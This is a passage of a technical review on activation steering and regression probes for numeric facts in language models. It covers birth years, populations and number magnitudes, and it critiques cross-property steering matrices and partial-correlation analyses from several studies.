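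Names can be tested this way by again starting both prompts with the name: "Lionel Messi. In what year was he born?" and "Lionel Messi. Was Cristiano Ronaldo born before him?" The same shift should then affect both answers consistently. Adding the footballers Zinedine Zidane, born in 1972, and Diego Maradona, born in 1960, makes the prediction more specific. The table shows how the model should answer "Was he born before Messi?" as an increasingly negative edit weight lowers Messi's stated birth year.

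| Messi's stated birth year | Ronaldo (1985) | Zidane (1972) | Maradona (1960) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1980 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 1968 | No | No | Yes |
| 1955 | No | No | No |

Each comparison should flip at about the edit weight where the stated year passes the other person's. Damage to the activation or a general preference for "no" probably wouldn't produce this pattern.

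### When the answer doesn't flip

If steering changes the birth year a model states for Messi but not its answer to a comparison, the model may not be using birth years to make that comparison. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten models with 1 to 32 billion parameters to compare entities on ten properties, including city population and mountain height, and to state each value separately. Ranking the entities by the models' own stated values gave consistently and substantially more correct answers than the models' direct comparisons did.

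The strongest shortcut was the order of the names. Qwen3 1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger entity was in the position it chose more often. Models also tended to choose the more popular entity, though this effect was smaller. Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the size El-Shangiti and colleagues tested, relied on these shortcuts even when their stated values were accurate. The 32-billion-parameter models were more likely to use their stated values when those values were reliable.

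Before applying any shift, a researcher should ask each comparison in both orders and keep only the pairs for which both answers agree with the model's stated values. This removes the pairs where the model clearly doesn't use those values, but it doesn't prove that the model uses them in the remaining pairs. The model could still answer correctly by relying on popularity, so the test should include both pairs in which the more famous person is older and pairs in which the more famous person is younger.

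### Written numbers, durations and distances

Comparing written numbers, unlike comparing names, doesn't require the model to recall two facts. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026), a single-author preprint, examined how models arrange and compare written quantities. Weber's law is the finding that the smallest difference people can notice grows in proportion to the quantity. The main tests used the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

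Cacioli put 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 into five sentences, averaged the activations for each number, and measured the distance between every pair of averages. He did the same for 19 durations, from one second to one year, and 14 distances, from one metre to 1,000 kilometres.

In both models and for all three kinds of quantity, activations in the second half of the layers tended to be farther apart when the quantities' logarithms differed more (rank correlations of 0.68 to 0.96). For numbers in Llama, the correlation peaked at 0.93 to 0.96, compared with 0.51 to 0.69 for differences between the numbers themselves. A linear scale never fitted best, although a power law fitted some of the duration results better than a logarithm did.

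The models' comparisons were much less consistent. When the questions mixed ways of writing numbers, as in "three dozen" against "twenty-eight", Llama answered 78.5% correctly and Mistral 74.8%. On durations and distances, both scored between 47% and 50%, which is no better than guessing. Cacioli concludes that ordered activations don't guarantee that a model can compare the values.

That may be true, but these scores are weak evidence for it because the questions also mixed units. Comparing a year with 200 days requires a conversion, which the activations apparently didn't reflect, since equal amounts in different units had less similar activations than different amounts in the same unit. Cacioli's preregistered plan required repeating the test with a single unit if this happened, but he didn't do so.

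Cacioli fitted a ridge regression to the logarithms of the numbers, then shifted the model's activations along the resulting direction at four strengths in 200 comparison questions. He measured the change in the probability of the answer and compared it with the effect of ten random directions. With only 26 averages and 4,096 dimensions, the regression fitted perfectly at every layer, so the fit was no evidence that the direction was right. He validated the direction using the first principal component, which correlated with the logarithm at more than 0.80.

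The preregistered version of the test, which used comparisons between numbers written as digits, failed. It reached 51.5% in Llama and 43.0% in Mistral, below Cacioli's 75% threshold for success. He attributes this to the models already answering 97.6% and 99.4% of these questions correctly, which left little room for a shift to change anything. But Mistral scored only 50% on another set of digit comparisons in the same study because it chose by position, so its answers evidently depend a lot on the prompt.

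Cacioli then repeated the test with the mixed-format questions as an exploratory analysis. For each model, the table compares an earlier layer with the layer where the logarithmic arrangement was clearest.

| Model and layer | Average change in probability | Ratio to random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 5 | 0.028 | 4.07 |
| Llama, layer 23 (clearest) | 0.001 | 1.22 |
| Mistral, layer 13 | 0.011 | 2.85 |
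| Mistral, layer 22 (clearest) | 0.001 | 2.29 |

In Llama, the direction had 4.1 times the effect of a random one in the early layer but only 1.2 times in the later layer. Even the early effect was small, at less than three percentage points. The size of the later effect is uncertain because the paper's text gives 0.011 and its table gives 0.001. In Mistral, the ratio hardly fell between the two layers, so the difference in specificity comes mainly from Llama.

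These are also averages of absolute changes, so they have EI's flaw of counting changes in either direction. For Llama's layer 5, though, Cacioli reports that the changes had the correct sign and grew steadily with the dose.

The ratio to a random direction's effect can also be high when the effect itself is negligible. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) describes a similar experiment on Llama 3 8B, with a direction that separates numbers by how many digits they have. The model's confidence changed most in early layers, with a change of 0.621 at layer 5 but only 0.010 at layer 27. The change at layer 27 was still 12 times the effect of a random direction, because random directions did almost nothing.

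### Why later shifts have little effect

Cacioli suggests that early layers hold magnitude in a form that the model uses for comparing, while later layers organize it for other purposes, such as predicting the next words. A simpler explanation is that a late shift comes after the model has made the comparison. In Qwen2.5 7B, Hindupur and colleagues found that an attention head in layer 14 copies the first number's value to the position of the second. Neurons in layers 14 and 15 then compare the two values there and write the result to a separate direction. Changing either number after that can't affect the comparison, even if the activations are still organized by magnitude.

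In the same model, El-Shangiti and colleagues' shifts to names stopped working around layer 16. The match fits the timing explanation well, but it is only suggestive because a model has to retrieve a birth year before comparing it.

The two studies suggest that, in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, shifting an activation along a fitted direction before the comparison is complete can affect the answer more than a random shift does. This applies to both people's birth and death years and written numbers. There is much less evidence that the answers change in the *right* direction. El-Shangiti and colleagues didn't measure this, and Cacioli reports it for only one layer of Llama, in an exploratory test.

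## Steering one property and measuring the others

In the tests so far, researchers pushed along one property's direction and asked about that same property. To find out whether birth year and population have separate directions or share one, a researcher has to push along one property's direction and ask about the other property. If a push along the birth-year direction also raises the height the model gives for a mountain, the direction is not specific to birth years.

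Heinzerling and Inui ran this cross-steering test on Llama 2 7B and 13B, with nine properties. For each ordered pair, they asked the model about the second property for 100 entities while adding shifts of increasing edit weight along a direction that PLS had found for the first property. They scored each pair as in the same-property tests, with a rank correlation averaged over the entities. The 81 averages form a nine-by-nine matrix. The diagonal contains the nine main effects, where both properties are the same, and the other 72 entries are side effects.

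Many of the pairs combine properties of different entity types. For example, to measure how the population direction affects birth years, the procedure takes a direction fitted on towns and countries and adds it to the model's representation of a person's name. People don't have populations, so it isn't obvious how the birth year should change.

### The two matrices

Both tables below have the shifted property in the rows and the measured property in the columns. The order differs from the paper's, so that the three properties of people come first and the five properties of places last. Inception, the year something was founded, belongs to neither group. This is the matrix for Llama 2 13B:

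| Shifted | Birth | Death | Work start | Inception | Elev. | Lat. | Long. | Pop. | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | **0.84** | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| Death year | 0.68 | **0.82** | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Work period start | 0.77 | 0.74 | **0.90** | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Inception | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.60 | **0.70** | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
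| Elevation | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.61 | **0.88** | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Latitude | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.58 | **0.76** | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Longitude | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.57 | **0.55** | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Population | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.51 | **0.65** | 0.54 |
| Area | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.34 | **0.54** |

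And this is the matrix for Llama 2 7B:

| Shifted | Birth | Death | Work start | Inception | Elev. | Lat. | Long. | Pop. | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | **0.82** | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Death year | 0.71 | **0.73** | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Work period start | 0.60 | 0.60 | **0.81** | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
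| Inception | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.46 | **0.53** | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| Elevation | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.56 | **0.80** | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Latitude | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.63 | **0.63** | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Longitude | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.40 | **0.49** | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Population | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.49 | **0.65** | 0.56 |
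| Area | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 | **0.49** |

The side effects are large in both models. In the 13B model, steering along the population direction shifts birth years more monotonically (0.76) than it shifts populations (0.65).

Heinzerling and Inui base their interpretation on the gap between main effects and side effects. In the 7B model, they report an average of 0.65 for main effects, not much more than the 0.53 for side effects. They suggest that the properties share a subspace that encodes a generic small-to-large range, which the model turns into a specific quantity depending on the context. In the 13B model, the reported averages are 0.85 and 0.58. They interpret the wider gap as a sign that the model has a mixture of generic subspaces and "more orthogonal" subspaces for individual properties.

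### The averages for the larger model don't match its matrix

Recomputing the averages from the printed matrices gives a different picture.

| Model | Main effect, stated | Main effect, from matrix | Side effect, stated | Side effect, from matrix | Gap, stated | Gap, from matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.16 |

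For the 7B model, the figures in the text match the matrix, apart from rounding. For the 13B model, the main effects in the matrix average 0.74, not the 0.85 given in the text, and only two of the nine exceed 0.85. The standard deviations also differ, with the text giving 0.07 for the main effects and 0.18 for the side effects, and the matrix giving 0.13 and 0.11.

The short and long versions of the paper have the same figures in the text, and Heinzerling and Inui's conference poster reprints the 13B matrix with the same values. A likely explanation is that the sentence about the 13B model describes a different run or a different selection of results. If the matrix is right, the two models have similar gaps, 0.16 and 0.13, and there is little reason to explain them differently.

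A smaller inconsistency is between the axis labels and the caption. The labels put the shifted (or "targeted") property in the rows. The caption's example is a side effect of 0.68 for birth-year shifts on death years, but according to the labels, 0.68 is the effect of death-year shifts on birth years, and the value for the caption's example is 0.66.

The figure's labels are probably right and its caption is probably wrong. In both models, the four properties that the model answers with a year have the four highest column averages, excluding the diagonal. The rows have no such pattern. This makes sense if the columns hold the measured property, because how easily an answer moves should depend on the kind of answer. Swapping the axes would not change the averages and gaps above, but the next comparison depends on which axis is which.

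### People and places

If each kind of entity had its own small-to-large code, place directions should mostly affect places and person directions mostly people. Averaging the side effects by entity type, excluding inception, tests this. The figures are for the 13B model, with those for the 7B model in brackets.

| Direction fitted on | Measured on people | Measured on places |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.70 (0.68) | 0.50 (0.51) |
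| Places | 0.62 (0.59) | 0.55 (0.51) |

The separation between entity types is weak, and the entity type being measured matters more than the type the direction was fitted on. Directions fitted on places move the dates of people in better order (0.62) than they move other properties of places (0.55). Measuring the same entity type the direction was fitted on adds only 0.05 to 0.08 in the 13B model, while measuring people rather than places adds 0.20 for person directions and 0.07 for place directions.

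Inception is a year but not a fact about a person, so it might show whether the model represents time in general. In the 13B model, directions for people's dates shift inception with an average score of 0.65, compared with 0.61 for place directions. This is little evidence that dates share something that populations and elevations lack.

Birth year is the extreme case. In the 13B model, the eight directions fitted on other properties move it with scores from 0.52 to 0.77, averaging 0.66. Since pushing along longitude, area or elevation raises birth year, pushing along any direction might raise it. The matrices have no rows for random directions, so they don't show how much of the 0.66 reflects shared structure. Each measured property needs its own random-direction control, because random directions could produce a score of 0.6 for birth year but a much lower one for longitude.

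### Strong shifts and easily moved answers

*Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger matrix of this kind, with 20 human values such as achievement and benevolence instead of numeric properties. Each raw score in any such matrix combines how strong the shift is in general, how easily the measured property moves, and the effect specific to that pair.

A simple fit to the numeric matrices can separate them. The fit treats each side effect as an overall average plus a row effect for the shifted property and a column effect for the measured one, all estimated from the 72 side effects alone. It then gives the score expected in each diagonal cell if the property's own direction had no special connection to it. The actual score minus the expected one is the direction's advantage on its own property.

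| Property | Actual, 13B | Expected, 13B | Advantage, 13B | Advantage, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elevation | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Work period start | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Latitude | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Birth year | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Death year | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Inception | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Population | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
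| Longitude | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Area | 0.54 | 0.60 | −0.06 | −0.05 |

The result doesn't depend on which axis holds the shifted property. Elevation and work period start have the largest advantage in both models, and area has none in either. The advantage is larger in the 13B model for five properties and smaller for four, so the models again look similar.

Elevation's position is surprising because it had by far the worst regression fit. In the matrix for the 13B model, elevation's own direction reaches 0.88 for elevation, while directions fitted on other properties average only 0.55. This counts against the explanation that a push in almost any direction raises an elevation answer. The fitted direction evidently captures something specific to elevation, even though the regression predicted the answers poorly.

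Much less of the score is specific to the property for birth year, which most of the earlier experiments used. The birth-year score is 0.84, only 0.18 above what the fit predicts for a direction with no special connection to birth year.

### Why is every side effect positive?

All 144 side effects in the two matrices are positive, and the smallest is 0.23. This is odd for elevation and population because, as Heinzerling and Inui note, higher places tend to have smaller populations. A model with consistent facts should therefore lower the population as the elevation rises. In the 13B matrix, however, pushing along the elevation direction affects population with a score of 0.51, and pushing along the population direction affects elevation with a score of 0.67.

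A shared magnitude direction would explain the positive signs, but they could also come from the procedure, because the sign of a PLS component is a convention. Reversing a component and its coefficient together leaves every prediction unchanged. All six components for Popper's birth year have positive scores, so the researchers apparently chose the signs to make a positive edit weight mean a later birth.

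If the paper fixed each component's sign using only the shifted property, a positive side effect is informative because it could have been negative. If it fixed the signs separately for each pair of properties, or averaged the absolute values of the correlations, every entry would be positive whatever the model does. The paper defines the score as an ordinary mean correlation, which suggests that it kept the signs, but it doesn't specify how it oriented the components.

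The paper also doesn't specify which component fills each cell, and this choice could produce the same result. Suppose each of six components has a side effect of 0.6 or −0.6, with equal chances. The true average is zero. But if the researcher keeps the highest-scoring of the six for each pair, the score is 0.6 in 63 cases out of 64, and the average is about 0.58, close to the published averages. Anyone repeating the test should choose the component and its sign on the shifted property, using separate entities, and keep both fixed for all nine questions.

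### A rank correlation can't measure how much two properties share

Even with the signs settled, the scores would not show how much two properties' directions overlap. Suppose properties A and B have unit directions $u_A$ and $u_B$ that overlap a little, with $u_A \cdot u_B = 0.2$. Suppose also that the later layers read each property perfectly, so the answer for A rises whenever $x \cdot u_A$ rises, and the answer for B rises whenever $x \cdot u_B$ does.

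Adding $\alpha u_A$ changes the two measurements by

$$(\alpha u_A)\cdot u_A = \alpha, \qquad (\alpha u_A)\cdot u_B = 0.2\,\alpha .$$

A shift of 10 units along A's direction therefore moves B by 2 units, a fifth of the effect on A. B's answers still rise at every step, so the rank correlation is 1 for both properties. It would also be 1 for an overlap of 0.9 or 0.01, because in this noiseless case the correlation depends only on the sign of the overlap.

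Random directions have the same problem. A random direction has a tiny overlap with any given direction, but the overlap is almost never exactly zero, so with noiseless readouts a random direction would score 1 or −1 on every property.

Errors and plateaus in real answers lower the scores, but the scores still don't measure overlap. If the edit weights run evenly from −10 to 10, the overlap is 0.2, and both measurements have a random error with a standard deviation of 2, the correlations are about 0.94 for A and 0.50 for B. If the error's standard deviation falls to 0.5 and the directions stay the same, the correlations rise to above 0.99 for A and 0.92 for B. A model that answers less erratically could therefore show larger side effects even if its properties overlap no more.

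Noise may also explain why the matrices are asymmetric. In the 13B model, the population direction moves birth year with a score of 0.76, but the birth-year direction moves population with a score of only 0.36. The overlap between two directions is the same both ways, so it would not produce this difference by itself. Population answers may be noisier, or the later layers may read population along a direction other than the one PLS found.

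### A matrix of slopes

A slope keeps the information that a rank correlation throws away, namely how far the answer moves. Slopes in raw units are hard to compare, though, since one is in years per unit of edit weight and another in metres. A fairer measure is

$$S_{pq} = \frac{\sigma_p}{\tau_q}\cdot\frac{\text{change in the answer for } q}{\text{change in edit weight along } u_p},$$

where $\sigma_p$ is the standard deviation of real entities' scores along the direction for $p$, and $\tau_q$ is the standard deviation of the model's ordinary answers for $q$. $S_{pq}$ is then the number of standard deviations by which $q$ moves when the activation moves by one standard deviation along $p$'s direction.

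As an invented example, suppose scores along the birth-year direction have a standard deviation of 8, and adding 8 units raises the model's answers by 48 years for birth year and 60 metres for elevation. If the standard deviations of birth years and elevations are 60 years and 400 metres, the standardized slopes are 0.8 and 0.15. Both series of answers might have a rank correlation near 1 with the amount added.

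Answers about population and area should again be converted to logarithms, and the shifts should be small enough that the answers stay plausible. An effect that is the same for positive and negative edit weights, such as general confusion that makes every answer larger, does not change the slope.

### What the three hypotheses predict

The earlier formula for the hypotheses was $u_p = a_p m + b_p s_p$, where $m$ is the shared magnitude direction and $s_p$ is specific to property $p$. The later layers need a matching description. Let the answer for $q$, in standard units, respond to the activation along $g_q = c_q m + d_q s_q$. If $m$ and all the specific directions have length one and are perpendicular to each other, and the edit weights are in standard units too, the slopes are

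$$S_{pq} = a_p c_q \quad (p \neq q), \qquad S_{pp} = a_p c_p + b_p d_p .$$

With one shared direction, $b_p$ and $d_p$ are zero. Every cell, including those on the diagonal, is then the strength of the shift, $a_p$, times the sensitivity of the answer, $c_q$, so all the rows are proportional to each other. With separate directions, $a_p$ and $c_q$ are zero, so there are no side effects. In a mixture, the side effects still have proportional rows, but the diagonal cells are larger than that pattern predicts.

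A single number for each pair distinguishes these cases:

$$K_{pq} = \frac{S_{pq}\,S_{qp}}{S_{pp}\,S_{qq}} .$$

The ratio compares the two side effects with the two main effects. Changing units doesn't affect it, because each row and each column appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator.

| Hypothesis | Side effects | Diagonal | $K_{pq}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared direction | Rows proportional | Fits the same pattern | 1 |
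| Separate directions | Zero | Positive | 0 |
| Mixture | Rows proportional | Above the pattern | Between 0 and 1 |

In the example with an overlap of 0.2, the slopes are 1 on the diagonal and 0.2 off it, so $K = 0.04$, and its square root equals the overlap. For a mixture with $a = c = 0.6$ and $b = d = 0.8$, the main effects are 1, the side effects are 0.36 and $K$ is about 0.13. In both examples, a matrix of noiseless rank correlations would have 1 in every cell.

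The mixture also makes a prediction that could fail. If a single magnitude direction causes all the side effects, then for four different properties $p, q, r, t$,

$$S_{pr}\,S_{qt} = S_{pt}\,S_{qr} .$$

If the model encoded time and space separately, this rule would fail, because steering birth year would strongly affect death year and inception but barely affect elevation. Two side effects with opposite signs would also count against a single shared direction, because they would make $K$ negative.

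But proportional rows don't prove that the shared part means "larger". Shifts that make the model less sure of its answers could produce the same pattern if some shifts are generally stronger and some answers generally more sensitive. Adding random directions as extra rows would help, because those rows should be close to zero if the shared part really represents magnitude, but the reverse-coded question is a more direct check.

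Comparing slopes could also answer the question Heinzerling and Inui raise about the units of a shared direction. The raw slopes in a row would be equal if one shift added the same number to every property, whereas the standardized slopes would be equal if it made a comparably large change to each.

### Slope matrices for behaviours

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) built a matrix of slopes for 67 behaviours, such as conciseness, thoroughness and refusal, using two Gemma 3 models and Qwen2.5 7B. For each behaviour they could steer reliably, they found the range of strengths at which the text stayed coherent and generated answers at five strengths in that range. Another language model scored every answer on all 67 behaviours from 1 to 4. Each entry in the matrix is the signed slope of the score against steering strength, averaged over 96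 prompts. No published matrix of this kind covers numeric properties such as birth years and populations.

They also ran a control with random directions, which the numeric matrices lack. Random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007, while the median significant side effect was 0.20 to 0.25. Between a third and a half of all pairs had a significant side effect.

A single pattern explained about 64% of the variance in the matrix. It was mostly a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, with initiative and depth of explanation on one side and concise responses on the other, although its dominance suggests a shared direction. About half the significant side effects remained largely unchanged when the pattern was removed. A dominant pattern in a matrix for numeric attributes would need the same scrutiny before it could be interpreted as magnitude.

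The size of a side effect depended mainly on which behaviour was measured, while its sign depended on the pair of behaviours. Birth year is similar in that it shifts when nearly any other attribute is steered. When steering each behaviour in a pair significantly affected the other, the two effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26% of cases. In the smaller Gemma model, for example, steering towards thoroughness increased disclosure of uncertainty, but steering towards disclosure made the answers less thorough. Side effects in general therefore do not follow the pattern of the numeric matrices, where every cell has a positive rank correlation.

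### Comparing the directions themselves

Measuring the overlap between the fitted directions, without steering, would take much less compute. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) uses these overlaps to predict how steering towards one value spills over to others. It then checks the prediction by asking a judge which of two responses emphasizes a value more. It subtracts the spillover from the intended effect to get a net effect, which is similar to the gap between main effects and side effects in the numeric matrices.

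Ong and colleagues found that the overlap between steering directions predicted side effects poorly, with the best of several similarity measures explaining at most 23% of the variation. Overlap is the same whichever property is steered, so it can't predict cases where steering $p$ raises $q$ but steering $q$ lowers $p$. The slope $S_{pq}$ depends on the overlap between $p$'s steering direction and the direction along which the model reads $q$, which may differ from $q$'s own steering direction.

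They had more success by keeping the two apart. They fitted a probe for each behaviour at a later layer, and a linear map that predicts the activations there from those at the layer where the shift enters. The forecast is

$$\hat S_{pq} = (W u_p)\cdot r_q ,$$

where $W$ is the map and $r_q$ is the probe. Both come from ordinary text without any steering. Among the largest predicted effects, the forecast had the right sign 68 to 78% of the time. Its rank correlation with the measured side effects was still only 0.27 to 0.39, so it can suggest which pairs to test but can't replace the test.

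Abootorabi and colleagues subtract the average of all 20 steering directions before measuring overlaps, which suits their aim of finding which values are closer to each other than to the rest. Researchers comparing directions for numeric properties should be careful about doing the same. A shared magnitude direction would show up in the average of the nine directions, so subtracting that average would remove most of what they are looking for.

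The full steering test is still practical. Nine directions, nine questions, 100 entities and five edit weights require 40,500 short answers, and 19 random directions add another 85,500. The total of 126,000 is close to the number of longer texts that Ong and colleagues generated for each of their models, about 128,000.

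## Telling a shared code from real correlations

When steering one property also changes another, the two may share a magnitude direction, or the model may just be keeping its answers consistent with real-world correlations, as with birth and death years. Larger areas, for example, tend to hold more people.

Takagi and colleagues measured these real correlations across thousands of Wikidata entities. Birth year had a rank correlation of 0.96 with death year and 0.98 with the year a person started work. Area and population correlated at 0.57. Most other pairs of place properties were weakly related, such as elevation and population (−0.09) and latitude and longitude (0.05).

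Real correlations seem to explain little of the side effects between place properties in Heinzerling and Inui's matrix for Llama 2 13B. Of the ten pairs of place properties, area and population have the strongest real correlation but the lowest side effect, 0.44 when averaged over both directions of steering. Area and longitude have the highest side effect, 0.66, although they are almost uncorrelated (0.04). Area and latitude have the second highest, 0.63, but larger places tend to lie at lower latitudes (−0.26), so if the model inferred one from the other, the two should have moved in opposite directions. This last point assumes that the positive signs in the matrix are genuine. Real correlations could explain more of the side effects among people, since birth year and work start have both the strongest correlation and the largest side effect.

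### Fitting on one property and predicting another

Takagi and colleagues looked for a shared code without steering the language models, which were Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and Qwen2.5 3B and 32B. They fitted PLS regressions on the 2024 data, with 1,000 entities per property, and tested them on new entities for which Wikidata lists every relevant property. These were 402 people with a birth year, a death year and a work start, and 777 places with an area, elevation, population, latitude and longitude.

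To test transfer from population to area, for example, they applied the regression fitted on population to the activations from questions such as "What is the area of Texas?" The score is the rank correlation between the regression's predictions and the true areas. They ranked combinations of layer and number of PLS components by how well the regression predicted the property it was fitted on, and averaged the results of the five best. As a control, they repeated everything with prompts that contained only the name, such as "Texas".

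The table gives the average size of the correlations, ignoring their signs.

| Model | Same property, question | Different property, question | Same property, name only | Different property, name only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.81 | 0.29 | 0.74 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.77 | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.19 |

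Takagi and colleagues conclude that the models reflect the real correlations and tend to exaggerate them. A rough calculation supports this for Llama 3.1 8B. The eight properties form 28 pairs, 15 of which combine a property of people with a property of places. If those 15 have no real correlation, the real correlations average 0.16 in size. A regression whose predictions correlate at 0.82 with its own property, with errors unrelated to anything else, would then correlate at only about 0.13 with the other properties, roughly half the measured 0.25.

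The excess could also arise without a shared code. Averages of absolute correlations are always above zero, and even an arbitrary direction in the activations would correlate somewhat with area or birth year. A comparison with random directions, or with regressions fitted to shuffled values, would show how much of the 0.25 is specific to numeric properties. The most informative pairs combine people and places, because neither lifespan nor geography connects a person's birth year to a regression fitted on towns. For these pairs, Takagi and colleagues report only that the correlations varied between models and were sometimes moderate in the Llama models.

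If a shared magnitude direction held whichever value the question asks for, a regression fitted on one property should transfer to another much better when the prompt asks about that other property than when it gives only a name. Asking the question raised the average transfer score between properties from 0.20 to 0.29 in Llama 3.1 70B, but by only about 0.02 in the two Qwen models.

In their most striking example of overlap, the regression fitted on work start predicted birth year better than the one fitted on birth year. They take this as a sign that the model doesn't clearly separate the two properties. However, when two properties correlate at 0.98, a regression on either should predict both about equally well, and small differences in the training data can decide which does better. The test also favours the work-start regression, because everyone in the test set and everyone used to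 fit that regression has a recorded work start, while some people used to fit the birth-year regression may not. The few very early years in the birth-year data may also have distorted the birth-year regression.

### Partial correlation

Takagi and colleagues used partial correlation to separate the property a regression was fitted to predict from related properties. Partial correlation measures how closely two quantities are related after removing what a third explains.

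As an invented example, suppose a regression fitted on population makes predictions for a group of towns. The predictions have a correlation of 0.70 with the towns' populations and 0.60 with their areas, and population and area correlate at 0.80. The 0.60 looks like evidence that the regression also picks up area. But predictions that contained information only about population would already correlate with area at $0.70 \times 0.80 = 0.56$, which leaves just 0.04 to explain. Partial correlation rescales this remainder by the variation that population doesn't account for:

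$$\frac{0.60 - 0.70 \times 0.80}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.70^2)(1 - 0.80^2)}} = \frac{0.04}{0.43} \approx 0.09 .$$

The same method can check whether the predictions still follow population after controlling for area:

$$\frac{0.70 - 0.60 \times 0.80}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.60^2)(1 - 0.80^2)}} = \frac{0.22}{0.48} \approx 0.46 .$$

So this regression mostly tracks population, and its apparent grasp of area is almost entirely a by-product.

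Takagi and colleagues call the second quantity fidelity and the first contamination. For a regression fitted on a source property $s$ and tested against a target property $t$, they are

$$\text{fidelity} = r(\hat Y_s, Y_s \mid Y_t), \qquad \text{contamination} = r(\hat Y_t, Y_t \mid Y_s).$$

Here $Y_s$ and $Y_t$ are the true values. Both $\hat Y_s$ and $\hat Y_t$ come from the regression fitted on $s$, but $\hat Y_s$ uses activations from questions about $s$ and $\hat Y_t$ uses activations from questions about $t$. (In the example, the same predictions serve for both, as they would with name-only prompts.)

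They computed both measures layer by layer. The table gives their approximate levels in Llama 3.1 8B.

| Regression fitted on | Tested against | Fidelity | Contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | Work start | Peaks above 0.3 | Below 0.2 |
| Work start | Birth year | Below 0.2 | Above 0.4 |
| Population | Area | Above 0.7 | Below 0.3 |
| Area | Population | Below 0.6 | Above 0.4 |

The uncorrected correlations between the properties don't show this asymmetry. For population and area, they are about the same in both directions. The birth-year regression mostly tracks birth year, while the work-start regression tracks birth year more than it tracks work start. The other models have similar patterns, with less contamination in Qwen2.5 32B.

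Takagi and colleagues suggest that models encode common facts more strongly, so the values of less common properties get mixed up with those of related properties. Training text probably mentions birth years far more often than career starts, and a model that hasn't learned when someone's career began can estimate it well by adding a couple of decades to the birth year. The activations for work start would then contain mostly birth-year information, even if the model had no general direction for "larger". A shared magnitude direction could also produce the asymmetry if the model used it more for work start than for birth year, so these results can't distinguish the two explanations.

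The figures for birth year and work start can also change considerably with a difference of 0.01 in how well the regression fits. When two properties correlate at 0.98, controlling for one leaves only 4% of the other's variance. If predictions then correlate at 0.80 with their own property and 0.79 with the other, fidelity is 0.21. If the two correlations swap, it falls to 0.05. The result for population and area is more reliable, because controlling for one leaves about two thirds of the other's variance.

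Another limitation is that partial correlation here controls only for the *true* value. If a model wrongly gives a town 500,000 inhabitants and estimates its area from that figure, some of that inference would remain after controlling for the true population and would look like overlap between the codes. Controlling for the model's expressed values as well would help. Takagi and colleagues also acknowledge that their method handles only one related property at a time.

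### Numbers in the example questions

In a second experiment, they tested whether other numbers in the prompt affect the answer. Before asking for the area of Sapporo, for instance, they gave the areas of Anaheim, Saanen, Yazd and Gdynia, all between 120 and 135. They did this for six properties, with 1,000 questions each and varying numbers of examples. They then computed the partial correlation between the model's answer and the average of the example answers, controlling for the correct answer.

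The more examples the prompt contained, the closer the answers moved to the examples. This happened in all four models, more strongly in the smaller ones. Takagi and colleagues discarded answers they couldn't extract a number from, less than 20% of the total.

PLS regressions on the activation at the final question mark, in prompts with eight examples, were also used to estimate the model's internal value. The examples shifted this value too. In the Llama models, the effect grew through the early layers, peaked in the middle ones and then declined. In the Qwen models, it first fell, then rose slowly and had a second peak in the late layers.

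The internal value correlated less strongly with the model's final answer than with the examples, and this gap was wider in the larger models. Larger models therefore seem better at stating the remembered fact even when the examples have distorted the value the regression reads. Takagi and colleagues suggest that these models use computations a low-dimensional linear regression doesn't capture.

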